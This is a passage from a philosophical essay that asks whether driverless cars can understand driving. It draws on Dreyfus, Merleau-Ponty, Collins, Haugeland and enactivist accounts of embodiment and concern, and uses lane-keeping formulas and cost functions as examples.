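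The order of movements matters too. In one example, Shavit compared backing into a parking space with driving in nose first, using the same car, space and starting position. With unlimited changes between forward and reverse, the car could stay half a metre from every obstacle either way. With only one change of direction, it could stay at least 44 centimetres away by backing in, but no more than about 17 by driving in forwards. So how easy a space is to enter depends on the car's shape, its steering and the number of corrections allowed, not on the driver's limbs.

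A driverless car has all the properties in these examples. It has a size, a turning circle and momentum, and its sensors are fixed to the body that has to fit through the gap. If "body" in premise 1 means anything with these properties, premise 2 is false. If it means a human body, premise 2 is true, but the example of the driver in the lane no longer supports premise 1.

In 1996 Dreyfus wrote that a disembodied network was so alien to human life because it had no up and down, front and back, or inside and outside, no preferred direction of movement and no tendency towards maximal grip. A driverless car has a front and a back, moves forwards more easily than backwards and carries people inside, so only the tendency towards maximal grip is in doubt. Dreyfus also concluded that networks would not acquire human skills until someone put them into robots with "a body structure like ours". A car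 is not shaped like a person, but human drivers also use their skill to move something shaped like a car.

Dreyfus didn't think every skill required a human body. He granted that a being without a body could master chess by playing on an imagined board, as long as it could perceive positions and act to change them. How human the body has to be therefore depends on the skill. Keeping to a lane and judging gaps seem to need only the car's body, while predicting what a frightened child will do might need a body more like ours.

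### Embodiment or only control

One could reply that having a car attached to a computer isn't the same as being embodied. A simple lane-keeping program illustrates the worry. It might set the curvature of the car's path, κ, by the formula

κ = −k₁e − k₂φ

Here e is the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre in metres, φ is the angle by which it points too far to the right, and the engineer chooses k₁ and k₂. If k₁ is 0.01 and the car is half a metre right of the centre but pointing straight ahead, it follows a leftward curve with a radius of 200 metres. As the car gets closer to the centre, it steers less. The program acts and gets feedback through a heavy moving body, yet few people would say it understands anything.

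A more elaborate example is Nvidia's *Safety Force Field*, a module in its driving software. It uses the car's motion and the obstacles around it to predict whether they will collide even after everyone involved carries out a safety procedure such as braking. If so, it limits what the car may do and corrects any command that breaks the limit. The module responds to danger in relation to the car's own movement, as Gibson and Crooks's driver does. But it covers only collisions, and engineers chose what it should respond to.

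Dreyfus can't dismiss feedback as mere control, though, because he used it to explain maximal grip. In a note to his 2007 paper, he answered the objection that people seldom feel a pull towards an optimum. He compared them to a pilot following an airport's radio beacon, which gives no warning while the plane is on course and a stronger warning the further it strays. The lane-keeping formula works on the same principle.

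Dreyfus's account of skill goes further than the beacon, because he thought that a skilled person also keeps refining what counts as a good position. The program always aims for the centre of the lane, whereas a good driver moves left for a wobbling cyclist and right when an oncoming truck is over the line. A trained network can learn these adjustments from recordings, without anyone specifying the best position for each case. It may also learn which gaps the recorded car fits through without having a number for the car's width, which would make it more like Merleau-Ponty's driver than the program is.

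Dreyfus required the intentional arc as well as a body in a feedback loop, as his criticism of Rodney Brooks's robots shows. The robots had bodies, sensors and motors, and Brooks said Dreyfus was right that the way people operate in the world is closely tied to their having bodies. But Dreyfus compared the robots to ants, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, and Brooks had put off the question of how they might learn.

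A humanlike shape wasn't enough either. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett went on to plan Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, coordinate its eyes and hands, and protect itself. Dreyfus reported that Cog had achieved none of its goals and was already in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus thought the mistake was to assume that adding complexity to an artificial insect would lead to a human being.

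Driverless cars only partly answer Dreyfus's criticism of Brooks's robots. Their networks learn from experience and can respond to the same cone differently in different scenes. But a driver who skids on leaves sees leaves differently on the way home. If a Waymo skids, the company's engineers have to collect the recording, retrain or edit the software, and install the new version, perhaps weeks later. Experience can therefore change how the fleet perceives the road, but only through the engineers' work. Dreyfus might deny that this process is an intentional arc. It is slow, although all the cars benefit from what one of them has encountered.

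Engineers could test how far a car's body has become part of its skill by putting software trained on one model of car into a longer and wider vehicle. They would measure how much driving the software needs before it judges gaps as well as it did in the original car. The organist needed an hour to adjust to an unfamiliar organ. If the software needed only the new dimensions and a short drive, it would have something like Merleau-Ponty's body schema. If it needed a large new set of recordings, it would have learned only what the original car can do.

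### Dreyfus's demand for a body like ours

Dreyfus ended his 2007 paper by arguing that a machine would need far more than a body and the ability to learn for things to matter to it as they do to people. He had just argued that Walter Freeman's model of the rabbit's brain might show how a brain responds directly to what matters. But what matters to an animal depends on its needs, its size and its ways of moving. Dreyfus wrote that programmers would therefore have to include a model of a body "very much like ours", with its desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought they had no chance of building such a model.

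This demand combines several requirements that can be judged separately. Collins thought that one of them, the cultural background, depended on socialisation. Needs, pleasures and pains concern whether anything is at stake for the machine. The only strictly bodily requirements left are size and ways of moving, and in most driving the size and movement that matter are the car's.

Koloskov (2021), in *The Temporality of Maximal Grip*, criticises Dreyfus for treating the body as a condition of experience that is not itself part of experience. The example of the driver in the lane gives this criticism some support. If learning to drive can extend a person's body schema to the bumpers, then the body that shapes perception isn't fixed by human anatomy. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that the driver already had a human body to extend, whereas the software starts with only the car. This is a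 difference in how they would acquire the skill, but it doesn't show that the software can't acquire it.

### Perceiving the road differently

Even if a car can't perceive the road as people do, it may perceive it well enough to drive. People also differ in how they perceive it. *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians* notes that the field of safe travel varies with a driver's experience, the safety distances she prefers and how large she thinks the car is.

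Human perception also has faults that a car would do better without. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving* reports that darkness impairs people's ability to detect and recognise objects much more than their ability to stay in lane and keep their distance. A driver may therefore steer comfortably at a speed too high for her to recognise a dark object in time. Lidar supplies its own light, and the Uber car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg in good time despite the darkness.

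Another difference Dreyfus saw between human and machine perception is that people can "manipulate an object in order to recognize it", whereas computers have to recognise it first (a 1967 remark quoted in Coeckelbergh, 2018, *Skillful coping with and through technologies*). A driver who suspects ice, for example, may touch the brakes gently to feel whether the tyres grip. But a car can also test the grip, by braking lightly and comparing the speeds of its wheels. Even though the car feels nothing, this gives it the information it needs to choose a safe speed.

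The difference matters more when the car has to judge what a person's body can do. If an old man is holding a railing at an icy kerb, a driver who has walked on ice can see that he won't be able to hurry. A car has no experience of walking, so it has to learn this from recordings of pedestrians or from what people have written, and there may be few recordings of people like him.

Cars also have to allow for how the road looks to others. *How Does a Walker Pass Between Two People Standing in Different Configurations?* points out that Gibson and Crooks expected drivers to take account of each other's fields. A car that can measure distances to the centimetre and hold its course precisely could pass a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare and not hit her, but she would be terrified and might swerve. The car has to predict her fear in order to leave more room, but it doesn't have to feel it. So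 it may perceive its own path in an entirely inhuman way, provided it has a fairly good model of how people perceive theirs.

### People with severe bodily limits

Collins objected that Dreyfus had exaggerated how much an individual's body matters. In *The New Orthodoxy*, he distinguished two claims. The social embodiment thesis, which he accepted, is that the typical body of a species shapes that species' way of living. For example, people would hardly talk about chairs if they couldn't bend their knees. The minimal embodiment thesis is that a person whose body is very different from the typical one can still share almost all of this way of living, because she can acquire it through language. She needs only enough of a body to take part in conversation, which might be little more than a brain, a larynx and ears.

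Collins compared damage to a person's body with injury to a rabbit. A rabbit that loses two legs can no longer live much like other rabbits, but its offspring will still have four. Similarly, he argued, damage to a person's body need not show in the language she speaks. One of his examples was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had never used her hands, and had learned about the world largely from books that other people read to her.

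Collins also cited experiments in which judges talked with colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision and could not tell them apart. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Similarly, a sociologist who had spent a long time among gravitational-wave physicists passed as one of them when physicists questioned him. Collins called this fluency interactional expertise, as opposed to the contributory expertise of people who can do the work themselves.

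Collins notes that the interpretation of these cases was disputed in a 2007 paper he wrote with Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger. Dreyfus's 1996 paper doesn't mention Collins but contains material for a reply. In it, Dreyfus reported that Merleau-Ponty considered the body's capacity to act, the "I can", essential, but not its structure. Dreyfus thought the structure was essential too, because it leads people to see the same things as similar. But several of the features he listed are very general, and Madeleine had them. She could not use her hands, but she had a front and a back, and an inside and an outside. In these respects she had much more of a body than a computer that receives only text.

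Collins's experiments are also difficult to apply to driving, because they test only how people talk. A colour-blind driver may discuss red lights as fluently as anyone, but he may have to tell red from green by the position of the lamp. Language lets him understand what a red light means without perceiving the colour. Collins's objection is therefore stronger for situational understanding, which a passenger who can't drive may also have, than for know-how. This is less of a problem for a driverless car than it seems, because the car doesn't have to learn everything from language. It can learn to control its body by driving, and a language model can supply some of what people say about their own bodies.

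People who have never been able to walk are a more direct test of Dreyfus's view than Madeleine is, because they can drive with hand controls on the same roads as everyone else. They have to judge whether a pedestrian will stumble or hurry without ever having done either on foot. They probably judge this as well as other drivers, though that would need testing. If they do, a driver doesn't need to share a pedestrian's way of moving to understand him. But these drivers, like the pedestrian, have bodies that a collision could hurt, and a driverless car does not.

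## Whether understanding requires that something be at stake

Concern means having something at stake, so that situations matter to the agent. A driverless car seems to lack concern, because it can't be hurt and doesn't mind being late. Dreyfus thought that learners need concern to get beyond competence, and that a situation has meaning only for a being to whom things matter.

### Learning from mistakes that hurt

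In the Dreyfus brothers' account of skill, emotion becomes important at the third of the five stages, competence. A driver at that stage is relieved if he gets round an off-ramp without anyone honking and shaken if he starts to skid. The brothers also describe a driver in a hurry who overtakes dangerously and avoids a crash only because the other driver reacts quickly. They thought that if he responded by revising his rules, for example by deciding never to rush again, he would become timid and remain no better than competent. He would have a much better chance of becoming a relaxed expert if he felt the fright fully without analysing what went wrong.

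The brothers' explanation is that good and bad experiences strengthen successful responses and inhibit unsuccessful ones. The learner also has to feel good and bad about the right things. Hubert Dreyfus told Shields and colleagues that someone who enjoyed skidding round curves would never become a good driver, though he might become a good stunt driver. He also cited Patricia Benner's work on nurses. Those who cared whether a patient died with dignity, and felt bad when they handled a death badly, could become experts. Others found their failures too painful to face, treated the work like a business and never got beyond competence.

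The nursing evidence, as Dreyfus describes it, doesn't separate the effect of nurses' feelings from the effects of whatever accompanies them. Nurses who care about their patients probably also watch them more closely, for example. Reinforcement learning strengthens and inhibits responses using a number instead of a feeling. The example of the stunt driver fits this method fairly well, since a network rewarded for skidding would learn to skid. Engineers could also imitate the lasting effect of a fright by giving near misses extra weight in training. People may well need feelings to become experts, but that is little reason to think machines do.

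### Haugeland and the frightened rat

Concern is harder to replace in its second role. Dreyfus wrote that "facts and rules are, by themselves, meaningless" (quoted in Froese, 2007, *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*). In his view, a programmer who labels some facts as relevant has only added more facts.

The philosopher John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus, said more bluntly that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* recounts an example from his 1979 essay on language. A woman had a tame white rat that followed her around campus. When a dog frightened it, it ran so far up her trouser leg that she might have crushed it by moving. She "sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator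 could choose correctly only by appreciating the woman's embarrassment, which requires a sense of oneself as something that can be compromised.

Language models now translate such stories correctly, although it is doubtful that anything embarrasses them. Haugeland was therefore probably wrong about what translation requires. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) revives his argument and applies it to language models, treating care and responsibility as conditions for understanding. A defender can still say that a model picks the right word without appreciating the embarrassment. But then picking the right word is no longer evidence that a translator appreciates the embarrassment, as Haugeland took it to be.

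Haugeland gave a more general reason in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He said that a claim can be about something only if it can be wrong about it, and that scientists make progress because they care when theory and observation conflict. Someone who didn't care couldn't be a scientist. He was confident that computers cannot take responsibility in this way, because a person can refuse to follow a rule but a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program.

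Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) applies Haugeland's view to driving. A driver who sees someone walking through a usually empty junction brakes because the pedestrian changes the driver's own situation. Even if she kept her foot on the accelerator, she would be horribly aware of the consequences for both of them. A driverless car may brake just as promptly, but on this view it doesn't care whether it has got things right.

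### Concern in a living body

Enactivists, who hold that creatures make sense of the world by acting in it, think concern comes from being alive. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) describe an organism as a network of processes that keep one another going. If the processes stop, the organism falls apart, so its existence is precarious. It also has to turn away from lethal conditions before it reaches them. A bacterium, for example, moves towards chemicals it can feed on and away from ones that interfere with its metabolism. So things are good or bad for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks of them.

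A car isn't precarious in this way. An animal that runs out of energy dies, but a car with a flat battery is still a car and will work again once someone charges it. Froese also argued that the AI systems of 2007 had no identity of their own, because the researcher decided what counted as the agent. The same difficulty arises with a robotaxi, since the agent could be one car, the software that thousands of cars share, or the whole fleet with its remote staff.

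But precariousness can't be enough for concern. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) illustrate three kinds of fragility with a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid and usually breaks up if it hits something. It is a useful toy model, but hardly anyone would say that a glider minds breaking up.

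Enactivists can answer that a glider, unlike a bacterium, doesn't regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. *Living systems* objects that even an organism's interaction with its environment doesn't justify attributing purposes to it. Chemistry may fully explain why the bacterium swims towards sugar, with no reference to what it is trying to do. Even if the bacterium does have concern, it understands nothing about traffic, so concern is at most one of the things that understanding requires.

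### What matters, and to whom

Haugeland and the enactivists disagree about where concern comes from, but both support an argument of this form:

1. To understand a situation is to grasp how it matters.
2. Things matter only to a being with something at stake.
3. A driverless car has nothing at stake.
4. So it does not understand the situations it is in.

Some accounts of understanding don't require that anything matter to whoever understands. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites one by Mitchell and Krakauer, who characterise understanding as causal knowledge about concepts. By that standard, a car understands a stopped school bus if it knows that children are getting off and that some may cross where drivers can't see them. This is most of what a driver needs, but she must also grasp that hitting a child is far worse than waiting thirty seconds. Premise 1 is therefore reasonable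 if understanding a scene includes grasping what one should do in it.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition if it means that nothing matters to a being with nothing at stake. But the situation at the bus matters to the children and their parents, whether or not it matters to the driver. The argument needs a stronger premise to reach its conclusion, that only a being with something at stake can grasp what matters to others.

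Human examples can't settle whether this stronger premise is true, because every human being has something at stake. A historian who has never gone hungry can understand why a failed harvest terrified a village, but she has felt fear and loss herself. A con man may know exactly what his victim dreads losing without caring about her, but he cares about himself. Only a machine could show whether something with nothing at stake can grasp what matters to others.

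For driving, grasping what matters to others would probably be enough. A driver who waits behind a school bus is in little danger herself and waits for the sake of the children. She has to understand that a child may run out and be killed, and that this matters far more than the delay. If a car's software captured all this and used it correctly in unfamiliar scenes, it is hard to see what else the car would need to grasp about the bus.

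Concern for one's own continued existence, which enactivists treat as basic, might be the wrong kind of concern for a car. A car that cared only about its own survival might hit a cyclist to avoid a truck. Benner's nurses are a better model, because their concern was for their patients. Having something at stake can also make people drive worse. A driver may pass a stopped school bus because she is late for work and cares about getting there on time.

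### What a cost function supplies

Premise 3 might seem false, because developers do build something like preferences into cars. Planning software can give each possible path a cost and choose the lowest. A very simple cost function is

cost = seconds of delay + C × probability of a collision

where C is the number of seconds of delay that the designers treat as equal to one collision. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a parked van hides part of a crossing.

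| Option | Delay | Collision risk | Cost if C = 100,000 | Cost if C = 1 million | Cost if C = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past | 0 s | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Creep past | 5 s | 1 in a million | 5.1 | 6 | 105 |
| Wait for the van to leave | 60 s | None | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The car drives past with the smallest value of C, creeps past with the middle value and waits with the largest. With the middle value, a collision counts as much as about eleven and a half days of delay, which most people would find appalling.

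The numbers only rank the options. If the designers multiplied every cost by a thousand, the car would make the same choices, so a larger number doesn't mean that it minds more. If they made C negative, the same program would favour collisions just as efficiently. The car also doesn't suffer when the cost is high. In reinforcement learning, a poor reward changes the network, but this normally happens during training, and the finished network may not calculate a reward while it drives.

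Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether it uses its own standard to do so. A network trained by imitation neither evaluates its behaviour nor has its own standard. A control system continually compares its state with a target, but someone else sets the target. Reinforcement learning lets a system judge an action by its later consequences, but people still define the reward. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, so he has no obvious motive to understate what it achieves.

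But the problem can't be only that someone else set the standard. People don't choose to find pain unpleasant, and they learn much of what to be ashamed of from others. Dreyfus said that moral learners have to feel the regrets their culture considers appropriate. A more important difference is that a person who ignores danger may be injured or killed, while the car's software loses nothing that matters to it if the car crashes.

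The cost function therefore seems to express what is at stake for people, in numbers that engineers chose. Haugeland drew a similar distinction between derivative meaning, which a diagram gets from people who already mean something by it, and original meaning, which at least some human thoughts have. The stakes in a cost function look derivative in a similar way. They can still guide the car well, just as a diagram can guide a mechanic although the diagram itself has no understanding of engines.

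So premise 3 is probably true of today's cars, but not necessarily of every possible car. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) discusses a lecture in which the philosopher Margaret Boden said robots won't take over because they don't care. It accepts that no current computer has anything really the same as human motivation, but finds no convincing reason in her lecture why none ever could. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) proposes an artificial agent that regulates the conditions for its own continued organisation, and whose body could be simulated.

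Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. Robotaxis return to a depot to charge. If that counts as having something at stake, premise 3 is already false. Otherwise, defenders of the argument have to explain what is missing without simply ruling out everything that isn't alive.

### Two cars that behave alike

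Suppose two cars behave identically in every situation. Both wait for the school bus, stay behind the weaving patrol car and stop at the edge of a flood, but only one cares about the people around it. According to the argument, only that car can understand what is going on.

No road test could tell the cars apart, because the example makes them alike in everything such a test could measure. On this interpretation, the argument is about what kind of thing the car is, not how it will drive, so Waymo's crash record and its cars' blunders are not evidence either way. Anyone who cites a robotaxi in a closed lane as proof that computers don't care must also assume that caring affects behaviour.

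Lemelin would probably reject the example of the two cars. He contrasts additive accounts of understanding with transformative ones, and presents Haugeland's view as a critique of the additive kind. Roughly, an additive account treats care as an extra component that could be removed without changing anything else. The example seems to rely on such an account. If care instead shapes everything a being notices and does, the second car would need some other mechanism to produce exactly the same behaviour, and there may be none.

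This reply connects the argument with driving again, but evidence could now count against it. Haugeland seems to have been willing to accept that. John Searle had argued that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding a word. Haugeland thought Searle's argument missed the point, and said his own criticism of the early language programs was that they had failed. Froese was less hopeful about evidence from machines. He thought philosophical argument alone had reached a stalemate, and that the success of enactivism would depend less on progress in AI than on better ways of studying lived experience.

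### Whether concern makes skill flexible

Kiverstein and colleagues argue that an organism doesn't have to search through everything it knows to find what is relevant, because its needs already shape what it perceives. If they are right, having something at stake helps to solve the relevance problem, and machines with nothing at stake should have trouble when circumstances keep changing. They don't think a machine has to be alive to have something at stake. It might be enough for a robot to develop self-sustaining habits of perceiving and acting, which would give it something to protect. They acknowledged in 2022 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built the formal models their proposal needed.

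Researchers could test the idea by training two driving systems on the same recordings with the same amount of computing. One would have an ordinary reward. The other would also have to maintain its own ability to act, so that bad decisions left it with less control later. The researchers would then test both in simulated situations that neither had met, such as a flooded road. If the second system coped better, that would be some evidence that stakes help make skill flexible. But the researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a stake. Otherwise an enactivist could explain any failure by saying that the machine had no real stake.

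Existing cars provide only indirect evidence on this question. Rafiee and Sutton repeat Goddu and colleagues' argument that a system which has learned the sequence of traffic lights just by observing it has nothing to fall back on when a light breaks. Waymo's cars crossed junctions where the lights were out during the San Francisco blackout, but they were following a rule they already had.

Trained networks provide better evidence, because they have become better at picking out what is relevant even though nothing is at stake for them. This counts against the claim that all flexible behaviour requires concern. A follower of Dreyfus could reply that the networks rely on the concern of the drivers whose recordings they were trained on. That concern should then stop helping them in situations that nobody recorded. Driverless cars do seem to have more trouble in those situations, but so would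 any network with too few examples, whether or not anything was at stake for it.

Haugeland's remarks about science suggest a more specific test of how a car responds to signs that it has misjudged a situation. Unease tends to make a driver leave a closed lane she has strayed into, but some of Waymo's cars kept driving. Engineers could add a monitor that compares the software's predictions with the sensor readings and slows the car as the mismatch grows. If such monitors got cars out of unfamiliar mistakes as reliably as unease gets people out of them, a car wouldn't need to care to correct itself. If engineers had to build a new monitor for each kind of mistake, Haugeland's view would look more plausible.
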